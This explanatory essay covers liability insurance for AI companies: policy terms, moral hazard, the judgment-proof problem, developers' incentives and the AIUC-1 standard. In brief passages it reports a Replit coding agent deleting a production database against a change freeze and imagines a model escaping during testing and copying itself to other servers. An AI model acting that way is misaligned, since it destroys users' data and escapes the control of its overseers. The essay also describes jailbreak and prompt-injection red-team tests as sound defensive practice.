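# Insurance as a source of AI safety standards, and the AI catastrophes that cannot be insured

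## How liability insurance works and why AI companies need it

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer, in return for a regular payment, pays what its customer owes other people for harming them. Doctors, drivers and nuclear power plant operators carry it, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now want it too. An insurer loses money when a customer causes harm, so it has a reason to ask how careful customers are before selling them a policy, and to charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. Some AI governance researchers hope to use this incentive to make companies more careful. If insurers refused to cover untested AI systems, companies would have to test them even if no law required it. This approach has a limit, because some AI disasters could cost more than all insurers together could pay.

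### Who sues, and what the insurer promises

Air Canada is a deployer, meaning a business that uses an AI system in its own products or operations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the airline's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022. After a legal case, the airline had to honour the discount. One refund is a small loss, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to a hundred thousand customers, and the total loss would then be large enough to insure against.

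OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that a group of authors and The New York Times are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and that the family of a teenager who died by suicide is suing it over his use of ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues estimate that wrongful-death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the companies are rich and the people who died were young.

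On what grounds might such people win? For the United States, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, list four:

- Negligence: a company must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injury, and pays if it did not.
- Products liability: a commercial seller pays for injuries from a product with a defective design, manufacture or set of warnings, even if the seller was careful.
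- Abnormally dangerous activities: whoever carries on an unusual activity that stays risky even with reasonable care pays for the foreseeable harm.
- Employers' liability: an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf.

It is often hard to predict which of these a court would apply to a chatbot, and against whom. When a system fails because it is not capable enough for the job, or because it pursues goals that differ from the user's, Weil and colleagues expect liability to fall mostly on its developers and providers. When a person misuses the system, that person is liable. Whether the developer is liable as well is an important open question.

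A liability policy pays for the customer's legal defense and for the damages or settlement. It does not cover the customer's own losses, called first-party losses, which require a different kind of insurance. For example, a business has a first-party loss if it loses data the way one Replit user did, when the software company's coding agent deleted a production database after an instruction to freeze all changes.

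The premium is the price of the policy. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually for all claims in a year combined. The retention is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Suppose an airline buys a policy with a limit of $10 million and a retention of $250,000 (invented figures). The airline pays all of a $100,000 claim. On a $3 million claim, the airline pays $250,000 and the insurer pays $2.75 million. If a court awards $12 million, the insurer pays $10 million, and the airline pays the $250,000 retention plus the remaining $1.75 million.

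An exclusion removes a type of loss from a policy, and a word or two can make a large difference to what the insurer pays. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a guide for policyholders, contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with broader exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. Under the broader wording, an insurer might refuse to pay when an airline employee repeats a chatbot's mistake to a passenger in good faith. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, as opposed to affirmative cover, which names the AI losses it pays for.

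Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to accept a customer, on what conditions and at what price. The insurer has to make any safety demands as part of that decision.

### Towers and reinsurance

Insurers avoid risking too much on one customer, so a large company buys its cover in layers from several of them, an arrangement called a tower. In a hypothetical $100 million tower, insurer A pays the first $10 million of a loss, insurer B the next $40 million and insurer C the last $50 million. A judgment of $60 million costs A $10 million, B $40 million and C $10 million. C charges less for each dollar of cover than A does, because most losses never reach its layer. Since C pays only when a loss exceeds $50 million, it has much more reason to ask about the rare failure that could do $60 million of harm than about a chatbot that misquotes fares.

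Each of these insurers buys its own insurance from companies called reinsurers. A reinsurer may take a share of a whole class of business or of one unusual risk. This lets insurers write larger policies than they could alone and protects them when many customers claim at once. It also means that a reinsurer worried about a risk can reduce the coverage available, even though it doesn't deal with the customers directly.

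Insurers must be able to pay claims in a bad year as well as an average one. Regulators in Europe and the United States therefore make them hold capital beyond what they expect to pay out, typically enough to cover a year so bad that it should happen only once in two hundred years. Two customers may cost an insurer the same on average, one through many small claims and the other through a rare, enormous one. The insurer has to hold much more capital for the second customer, and it passes that cost on in the premium.

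A company must itself pay any part of a claim that exceeds its total insurance cover. In 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Insurance Journal (2025). One of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower, but all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI faced. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. It is unclear how much Anthropic is paying itself, according to EconoFact. OpenAI has considered setting aside some of its investors' money for such claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It had raised roughly $60 billion by the time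 of that article.

A company that pays its own losses in this way self-insures. Firms with $60 billion can consider it, but a start-up that sells a customer-service agent to banks can't, because one lost lawsuit might bankrupt it. The start-up also needs insurance to reassure large clients, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. These clients struggle to judge an unproven product, and proof of insurance shows them that an insurer with money at stake has assessed it. Trout has an interest in this argument because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), one of the start-ups competing in this market. He is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

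### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can also make matters worse, in two ways that economists have named.

Moral hazard is the loss of incentive to take care once someone else pays for the harm. For example, an airline might employ someone to read a sample of its chatbot's answers every day and correct the bad ones. If the airline then buys a policy that pays for wrong answers, the employee's work mostly saves the insurer money. The airline might let the employee go, and the chatbot would then mislead more passengers. A retention helps somewhat, since the airline still pays the first part of each loss. So does a policy term that requires the daily check, if the insurer can verify that it is being done.

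Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them from the safe ones. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that give financial advice. They look alike from outside, but one has robust filters on what it can say and people who oversee it, and the other has neither. If expected claims are $20,000 a year for the careful firm and $100,000 for the careless one (invented figures), an insurer that cannot see the difference charges both $60,000. The careful firm sees that it is overpaying and leaves, so the insurer has $60,000 in premiums and $100,000 in expected claims. The insurer then raises its price, and no careful firm will buy from it.

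Insurers need to find out which AI companies are careful, and there is some evidence that they can. Researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models got very different results from models of similar age and ability, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the companies' safeguards. An underwriter could run a similar test before setting a price. However, one kind of test for one kind of harm is weak evidence that testing would work for the whole market, and AIUC stands to gain if insurers come to believe in testing.

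### Why liability comes first

An insurer has a reason to prevent harm it may have to pay for. A liability policy covers only what the customer legally owes, so if nobody can sue the customer for some harm, the insurer has no reason to ask about it, however terrible it is.

In 2025 a working group convened to advise California on frontier AI published a draft report that suggested using insurance to push companies towards public safety. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on that draft, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected that it had overlooked the need for liability. A company that does not expect to be liable for harming customers or strangers has no reason to buy cover for such harm, and too little reason to prevent it. They argue that requiring every AI company to carry insurance would not fix this, because premiums would not reflect the risk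 of harm for which companies were unlikely to be held liable. Companies could escape liability because of gaps in the law, weak enforcement, a federal statute that overrides state law, or a safe harbour (a rule that shields a company from suits if it meets certain conditions).

Weil and colleagues consider a case of misuse in which a terrorist group builds a chemical or biological weapon with an AI system's help. The group would owe damages but would never pay them; lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. If the victims can sue the developer, its insurer will want to know how well the model refuses requests for help with weapons. Otherwise, the developer's safeguards don't affect the insurer's expected claims, and a policy should cost the same for a model with no safeguards as for one with excellent safeguards.

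Weil and Arnold wrote as advocates of liability, and their views are their own, not those of the Institute for Law & AI, which published them. Their logic seems right to me, but only for a particular class of harm.

Companies that deal with each other can create liability by contract. Sellers reports, for instance, that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear another party's losses without limit. A bystander has no such contract and can rely only on the law.

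Weil and Arnold compare liability to a tax on carbon emissions, since both make a company pay for the damage it does to others. They say that nobody can measure the risk of an AI system well enough to tax it in advance, but that courts will generally be able to trace a harm to a particular system afterwards. They give little support for the claim about tracing, and an anonymous attacker who runs a copied model on his own computer may leave little evidence.

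Even when a company is liable, its liability can differ from the harm it causes, and an insurer may then get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. Trout describes cases in cyber insurance in which lawyers supplied by insurers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of paying damages, but the company learned less about how to prevent another attack.

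Trout gives workplace injury as an example of the opposite. Once American law made employers clearly liable in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. The order of events fits Weil and Arnold's argument, but machinery also improved over those years, so it doesn't show how much of the fall the insurers caused.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

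Insurers and AI policy researchers use the term "catastrophic risk" for losses of very different sizes. In insurance, a catastrophe is a rare and severe loss of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Anthropic's copyright settlement would qualify by size alone. In AI policy, the word usually means something like an engineered pandemic, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or AI systems that escape human control. Trout and colleagues call these societal-scale risks and use $50 billion as a rule-of-thumb threshold.

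For scale, the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost some tens of billions of dollars, which is a catastrophe to an insurer but below the $50 billion line. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost it about $20 trillion. An insurer's "catastrophe cover" for AI may therefore pay for only a very small part of the losses that policy researchers fear.

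When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, it warned that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise. The warning appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated 26 October 2026, and is quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing also describes the market for AI cover as "nascent and evolving", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how much loss insurers could bear, although it comes from a company that has tried to buy the cover.

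Two questions follow for anyone who wants insurers to help govern AI. Can their demands make AI safer, and where does insurance stop?

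## When insurance makes companies safer and when it makes them careless

Insurance can make a company safer only if the company would otherwise take too little care. One common reason is that the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. A man with $30,000 loses everything whether a court orders him to pay $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger award gives him no extra reason to be careful.

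### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell modelled this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In the model, a company chooses how much care to take to avoid an accident. Care costs *x*, an accident causes harm *h*, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the company takes more care. The total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and the best level of care minimises this sum. At that level, one more dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

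A company whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* can never pay more than *y*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and stops adding precautions too soon. It may also take up an activity it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

An imaginary AI developer has $10 billion in assets. Each year its model has a 0.2% chance of causing $40 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by 0.1% of $40 billion, or $40 million a year, which is twice its cost. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by just $10 million a year. It declines the precaution because that saving is less than the $20 million cost.

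Now suppose an insurer covers the full $40 billion and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects. The premium is $80 million without the precaution and $40 million with it. The developer takes the precaution, because it costs $20 million and saves $40 million. However, if the insurer can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, the insurer charges the same premium either way. The insurer also pays for any accident, so the developer gains nothing from the precaution and has less reason to be careful than it had with no insurance.

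A real underwriter would notice some precautions and miss others. If the insurer lowered the premium by only a quarter of the true saving, the developer would gain $10 million from the precaution, the same as with no insurance. With a smaller discount, the developer would have less incentive to take the precaution than if it were uninsured. It would take this precaution only if the discount exceeded half of the true saving.

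Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached the same conclusion more generally: compulsory insurance tends to make policyholders more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and can make them less careful if insurers cannot.

The developer also has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. It expects to lose 0.2% of $10 billion, or $20 million a year, without insurance, but would pay at least $60 million for the premium and the precaution together. Most of the extra money would cover harm that victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a company with too few assets buys no cover if it cares only about its average costs. If it dislikes risk, it buys cover only when its assets exceed a certain level.

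Companies do buy insurance for other reasons, such as reassuring clients, but a client may accept a policy that covers far less than the losses from the worst accident. According to press reports, OpenAI had no more than $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. In the example, a $300 million policy would increase what the developer gains by taking the precaution from $10 million to $10.3 million, even if the insurer could observe everything.

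The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the required precautions owes nothing. If the developer had $15 billion in assets, the $20 million precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $15 million under strict liability, so it would not take the precaution. If a negligence rule required the precaution, taking it would remove the developer's entire expected liability of $30 million, so it would comply. Shavell therefore thought the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that companies take more care under strict liability when care costs money, so the comparison depends on how one models care.

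### Adding up the effects of insurance

Companies can also neglect safety for reasons unrelated to their ability to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) combines several such reasons in one model. Distortions (flaws in a company's incentives or judgment) usually reduce care below the level that would be best for society. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which reduces care further. But the insurer also tries to limit its claims by adjusting premiums, inspecting customers, refusing to cover reckless ones or paying for safety research. If these efforts raise care by more than moral hazard lowers it, insurance reduces harm overall, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

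In the $40 billion example, the developer would gain $40 million from the precaution, but the distortion reduces that gain to $10 million. Moral hazard reduces it to zero, and an observant insurer brings it back to $40 million. If the developer had faced the $40 million incentive from the start, the insurer could not have improved on it. The size of the distortions therefore limits how much insurance can help.

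Trout doesn't estimate the size of any distortion or of insurers' efforts. His model can identify where insurance might help, but it can't predict that the benefit will exceed the moral hazard.

Trout works for the AI insurance start-up AIUC, but he states in the paper that AIUC did not fund the research, and he says he completed it before joining the company. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research.

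### Can the largest developers pay?

Trout now concludes, to his own surprise, that other distortions matter more among frontier developers than judgment-proofness, which he treated as the main one in earlier work. He asks which developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most cover he thinks any company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Mistral, a French developer then worth about $6 billion, probably could not.

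OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to judge. In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, although by one estimate OpenAI had lost $5 billion the year before. Both are now worth hundreds of billions, so they could probably raise more money in an emergency than they could when Trout wrote. Anthropic has also agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and still sought a stock-market listing afterward.

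However, a company can't pay victims with its valuation. A valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and a $20 billion accident might lower those expectations just when the company needed to raise cash. Trout thinks OpenAI's investors might put in more money, or they might rush to sell, which could bankrupt the company.

Any developer is judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, by the lower of two estimates that Trout has used. If an AI system helped someone cause a similar pandemic, even Alphabet could not pay, and $20 billion of insurance, the amount in Trout's test, would cover about an eighth of one percent of the loss. Weil (2024) recognises this problem in *The limits of liability* and proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, but this would not help with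 a disaster that came without such a warning.

A rich company may still be careless. Trout thinks neither Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only a guess about two people, but it explains why he considers more than how much money their companies have.

### The race for customers

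Frontier developers compete to release capable models before their rivals. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Competition encourages some kinds of safety, because a chatbot that invents fewer facts is easier to sell to a bank. But precautions against rare disasters win few customers, and a developer that spends time and money on them may fall behind a rival.

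A developer that is losing money has even less reason to plan for rare disasters. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because of low profits or an accident. When low profits are the greater threat, the firm takes even less care than it would if limited assets were the only influence. For example, a start-up that will close next year unless its sales triple has little reason to worry about a 0.2% chance of an accident.

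As evidence that developers behave this way, Trout cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research deserved more priority. Fewer experts said it deserved "much more" priority when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout infers that companies especially neglect catastrophic risks.

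The press reports are better evidence than the survey because they describe what companies did, while the survey records what experts wanted. The survey's results also changed with the examples used. Neither source shows that competition caused the neglect or covers how developers have behaved in 2026.

Accurate premiums would not end the race between developers. Suppose the $20 million precaution also delays a new model by a month, during which a rival takes $100 million of the developer's profits. The precaution would then cost the developer $120 million and save it only $40 million on its premium, so the developer would refuse to take it. Society would lose much less, because the rival gains the $100 million.

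Trout accepts that fair premiums alone would leave this distortion in place, but he expects insurers to help by setting minimum safety standards. An insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race, so it could require the same precaution from all of them. If the precaution delayed every developer by a month, none would fall behind the others. This works only if developers can't avoid the requirement by switching to a less demanding insurer or going uninsured.

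### Research and reputations that rivals share

A developer that pays for safety research may also help its competitors. Weil describes such research as a public good because many companies can use an idea at once and ideas are hard to keep secret. Suppose a research project costs $30 million and would reduce the expected claims against each of five developers by $10 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would have a reason to pay because it would save $50 million.

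The insurer needs most of the market for this to work. If five insurers each covered one developer, they would have the same problem as the developers. Insurers sometimes fund research together, but Trout says this is the exception. He also doubts that insurers would pay for entirely new ways to build AI that none of their customers use, although some experts think AI will need such methods to be safe.

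It is unclear how much research is missing. Trout infers a shortage because exploratory research has a high initial cost and its results spread easily, but he doesn't measure the shortage. Developers have invested heavily in some safety techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers. These techniques also make products more useful, so the investment doesn't show that developers would pay for research that only prevents disasters.

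Competitors also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a public backlash. A serious AI accident could drive customers away from developers that had no part in it. Each developer benefits when the others are careful, but a careless developer bears only part of the losses from its own accident.

Even well-intentioned developers could release a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose ten developers independently consider releasing a similar dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. An insurer that covered all ten could compare their tests and warn any developer that had made a mistake.

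When Trout wrote, no AI accident had been large enough to test his argument about reputation, so he relied mainly on evidence from nuclear power. He admits that this evidence also supports sceptics, because nuclear operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island. He has more confidence in mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, because the owners would have a direct interest in one another's safety.

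### Bailouts and overconfidence

Some developers may expect the government to rescue them after a disaster. If AI becomes essential to the economy or the military, a government might lend a failing developer money or compensate its victims. The developer would then have less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call charity hazard.

The evidence for this distortion is weak. Trout notes that American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as important to national security, but he gives no example of a government rescuing a developer from its liabilities. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, he found, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services but received little lasting help. A government might also respond to an AI disaster with strict new rules, and a developer that expects such punishment has less reason to count on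 a rescue.

AI developers are plausibly overconfident about the risks they take. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be more optimistic and more willing to take risks than other people, according to research that Trout cites. Competition may make this worse, because the developer willing to move fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. That developer would learn its mistake from frequent small failures, but if the danger is a once-in-a-century disaster, it would learn too late. Insurers, by contrast, have dealt with catastrophes in other industries, and their regulators require them to prepare for rare ones.

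Yet the leaders of AI companies often talk about catastrophe. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10–25% chance of one on the scale of human civilisation. His company's application to sell shares also warns of catastrophic incidents. These leaders may still be optimistic in a narrower sense that Trout describes, in which a person judges the average risk correctly but believes that his own is lower.

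A founder might think that AI is very dangerous and that his company is the most likely to build it safely. He would then consider the insurer's price too high and buy little cover. Trout therefore thinks that governments would probably have to require insurance to correct this overconfidence.

### Why harm to strangers is different

All these distortions matter less when customers notice a failure. Suppose an AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's systems. The client may sue, but it can also cancel its contract, and other companies may choose a different agent when they hear what happened. The developer therefore has a reason to prevent such bugs even without liability. A liability policy doesn't replace the lost customers, so it creates less moral hazard.

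Customers can't always judge how safe a product is, but proof of insurance can reassure them. Insurers are already selling this kind of cover, so Trout sees less reason for governments to intervene in this part of the market.

Suppose a model escapes during testing, copies itself to other companies' servers and commits crimes before anyone stops it. The victims never bought anything from the developer, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. The developer's main financial reason to prevent this accident is its liability, which may exceed its assets. If it is also racing its rivals, it may not wait to improve the safeguards. Trout therefore expects insurance to reduce harm most when it covers rare, very large accidents that hurt third parties.

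The distinction isn't absolute, because a developer whose model attacked strangers would probably lose customers too. Studies of pollution insurance partly support Trout's view. He reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes increased harm or reduced it only slightly, while insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills appears to have reduced harm overall. But both kinds of pollution hurt strangers, so the studies support his claim about large accidents more than his claim about harm to strangers.

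Trout expects insurance to do the most good for accidents that insurers usually exclude and that developers have little reason to insure against, so he proposes that the law require developers to carry cover for them. This conclusion doesn't particularly favour the current business of his employer, AIUC. By his account, the AI policies on sale in 2025, including AIUC's, covered only small and medium-sized product failures.

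## How underwriting terms become safety requirements

An insurer influences its customers mainly through the contract. A policy can contain underwriting covenants, which make cover or its price depend on what the customer does. Trout notes in his essay for the Institute for Law & AI that an insurer can adjust prices, inspect customers, require them to meet safety standards before they get cover, and refuse to pay if they break the rules.

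### From application to claim

Suppose a start-up sells banks a customer-service agent that answers questions and issues small refunds. The start-up wants $10 million of liability cover, so it fills in a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent deals with the public, whether it acts or only recommends actions, and how closely people oversee it. Trout and colleagues also warn that applicants often give wrong answers because they misunderstand the question or lie.

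The start-up can lose its cover if it answers wrongly. British law requires a business to present its risks fairly and in a way that a prudent insurer would find reasonably clear. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that this discourages applicants from overwhelming the insurer with documents. The New York statute in Counsel Stack's *§ 3105 — Representations by the insured* defines a representation as a statement about the past or present that an applicant makes to obtain a policy, such as "we tested the agent last month". If the statement is false, the insurer can void the policy only if it would have refused to issue that policy had it known the truth. A promise about the future, such as "we will test it every quarter", is not a representation, so the insurer has to write it into the policy as a term.

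Next, the underwriter tests the agent or reads someone else's test results. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, went through this step before it bought cover for what its agents do when customers deploy them. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs' certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. The company says the results allowed "leading insurers" to offer AI-specific cover for the first time.

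The underwriter can then refuse to insure the start-up, offer it a policy with conditions, or charge it a lower premium if it has good safeguards. Cyber insurers, for example, take up to 25% off the premium for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues.

A test result soon goes out of date, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to keep checking after the sale. They propose audits in two rounds, with time in between to fix any faults. If the start-up left a fault unfixed, it would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. They also suggest that model providers such as OpenAI could tell insurers which version of a model a customer uses and whether the customer has switched off the provider's content filter. The start-up might reasonably hesitate to allow this.

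If a bank later sues the start-up over bad advice, a claims adjuster decides whether the policy covers the loss. The adjuster compares what the start-up did with what it had promised to do.

### What a broken promise costs

The consequences depend on the kind of term. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Example | What the start-up loses if it doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Condition precedent | Report an incident within 48 hours | The claim in question, although the policy continues |
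| Ordinary condition | Send the insurer a yearly list of minor faults | Usually little: the insurer must pay the claim and can only seek damages for the breach |
| Warranty | Have outside experts attack the agent every quarter | In the UK, usually its cover until it remedies the breach |
| Exclusion | No cover for medical advice | Nothing, because an exclusion is not a promise; the insurer simply doesn't pay for such losses |
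| Premium discount | 20% off for recording every action the agent takes | The discount, from the next renewal |

The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that labelling a term a condition precedent matters but doesn't settle whether it is one. If a court finds that the term is an ordinary condition, the insurer can claim only damages, which are usually small because the breach seldom costs the insurer much.

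A discount obtained with a false answer can also reduce what the insurer pays on a claim. Suppose the start-up honestly but wrongly says that it records every action, and so pays a premium of $80,000 instead of $100,000. If the mistake breached its duty of fair presentation, British law lets the insurer pay only 80% of a claim.

In Britain, breaching an insurance warranty used to end the insurer's liability automatically and permanently, according to *The Insurance Act 2015*, a guide by the broker Marsh. Under the Act itself, a breach only suspends cover, so the insurer owes nothing for losses that occur, or result from something that happens, between the breach and its remedy.

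Suppose the start-up warrants that outside experts will test its agent by 31 March, but they don't finish until 31 May. The insurer doesn't have to pay for losses from bad advice the agent gives a bank's customers in April or May, even if the bank doesn't lose money until August. Advice given in June is covered again.

If the start-up misses the March deadline, it can still remedy the breach under the Insurance Act 2015 once the risk becomes essentially what the parties originally had in mind. CMS, another law firm, gives the example of a shop that promises to install a burglar alarm by a certain date and installs it late. Its theft cover can resume once the alarm is in place.

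Section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 gives customers a further defence. If a thief steals a laptop full of customer records from the start-up's office in April, the start-up can still recover its loss if it shows that the missed test could not have increased the risk of that theft in those circumstances. According to the Act's official notes, the insurer may rely on a breach only if the breach could have affected the risk of the actual loss.

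The bad advice is a harder case for the start-up, because it would have to show that a test it never ran could not have caught the fault. That is difficult when even the maker of an AI system can't fully predict its behaviour. Businesses can also agree to harsher terms than the Act's, but only if the insurer makes them clear.

In New York, by contrast, a broken warranty defeats a claim only if the breach "materially increases the risk of loss, damage or injury" that the policy covers, according to the law's text on the New York State Senate's website. If the policy covers several distinct kinds of loss, the customer loses cover only for the kind that the warranty concerns, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Insurance Law*. The start-up therefore has a better chance of recovering its loss from the stolen laptop if its policy treats theft and bad advice as separate kinds of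 loss.

New York insurers may also act before there is a claim. Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 3426* lists grounds for cancelling a policy, including a violation of a policy condition when that violation substantially and materially increases the hazard.

These laws protect customers from losing cover over trivial mistakes, but they also make it riskier for an insurer to count on refusing a claim because the customer broke a promise. That may improve safety if it encourages insurers to check on customers earlier. Refusing a claim after an accident can't prevent the harm, and if the start-up has no money, its victims go unpaid.

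### AIUC-1 and the plan behind it

A shared standard saves underwriters from having to write their own safety requirements for every customer. AIUC, the start-up that employs Trout, published one called AIUC-1 in 2025. It has more than 50 controls (required safeguards or procedures) covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that AIUC-1 evaluates specific deployments of an agent. One company could therefore have a certified agent in one product and an uncertified agent in another.

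*What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, restates the requirements. One limits an agent to the data it needs for its task, depending on who is using it and in what circumstances. The start-up's agent, for example, could access the account of the customer it was helping but no other customer's. Another requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls every three months. These are the commands it uses to operate other software, such as a command to issue a refund. Companies must also have plans for AI failures and name the people accountable for them.

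AIUC-1 is more specific than the main alternatives. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards and frameworks deal with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact:

- AIUC-1 requires particular safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources, and makes certification depend on passing outside tests.
- The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names the problem and recommends safeguards, but it is voluntary.
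- STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has only a general control for checking outputs.
- ISO 42001, an international standard, doesn't mention hallucinations. It tells organisations to define and document their own checks.

The paper discloses that three of its authors work for AIUC. It also lists AIUC-1's disadvantages: the standard is rigid and burdensome, and it changes every quarter.

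*Underwriting Superintelligence*, a July 2025 essay, explains the plan behind AIUC-1 and predicts that standards, audits and insurance prices will correct one another. The standard specifies what a company should do, and auditors check whether it does. AIUC then bases the price and availability of cover on the audit, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Rune Kvist, an AIUC co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that this financial incentive was the point of the arrangement.

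In principle, insurers' losses and competition between them correct a standard that is too weak or too strict. Suppose certified AI agents keep giving bank customers wrong tax advice despite the safeguards the standard requires. Insurers lose money on the claims, so they demand a better safeguard or charge more. If they instead require an expensive test that prevents few losses, policyholders have a reason to look for a cheaper insurer.

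The correction may be slow, however, because useful claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters and standard-setters, according to Trout and colleagues. AIUC-1 might go through four revisions in that time, so its developers have to rely largely on tests and research, especially for rare disasters.

*What to Make of AIUC-1* describes how AIUC writes the standard, tests and certifies agents, and sells the insurance. The standards company BSI audits customers' policies and procedures, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, so AIUC isn't the only judge. But AIUC earns more when more companies pass. It would have a strong reason to be strict if it had to pay for the accidents of every agent it passed by mistake. In the ElevenLabs deal, however, other insurers appear to have taken on the risk, and it is unclear how much of a claim AIUC would pay itself.

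### Tests

An insurer can ask whether an agent has a safeguard or measure how well the safeguard works. Most agents have some defence against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules. Measuring how many of a thousand standard jailbreak attempts succeed is therefore more useful than asking whether a defence exists.

AIUC-1 requires measurements of this kind. To keep its certificate, a company must meet set thresholds in tests every quarter. An unofficial summary, aiuc1.pages.dev's *Security*, lists quarterly red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. For example, they try jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that the agent will read.

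Armilla, another seller of AI cover, issues policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. It also examines systems before offering cover and refuses to insure any medical diagnosis or mental-health applications, according to *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* on agentinsured-eu.pages.dev. This is a secondhand account from a website for insurance buyers, so it is weaker evidence than a policy would be.

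Trout and colleagues propose harder tests. They want red teams to hold long conversations with agents, because a model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the tenth attempt. For systems made of several agents, they suggest deliberately corrupting one agent's output to see whether the others catch the error or spread it.

If the start-up switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test, outside experts may not examine the new version for three months. An insurer could require a new test after every change, but it would need to define a change. A new model clearly counts, but the start-up may also edit the agent's instructions every day, and it couldn't pay for a full test each time. A sensible term might require a short automatic test after every edit, and a full test when the start-up changes the model or gives the agent a new power, such as moving money.

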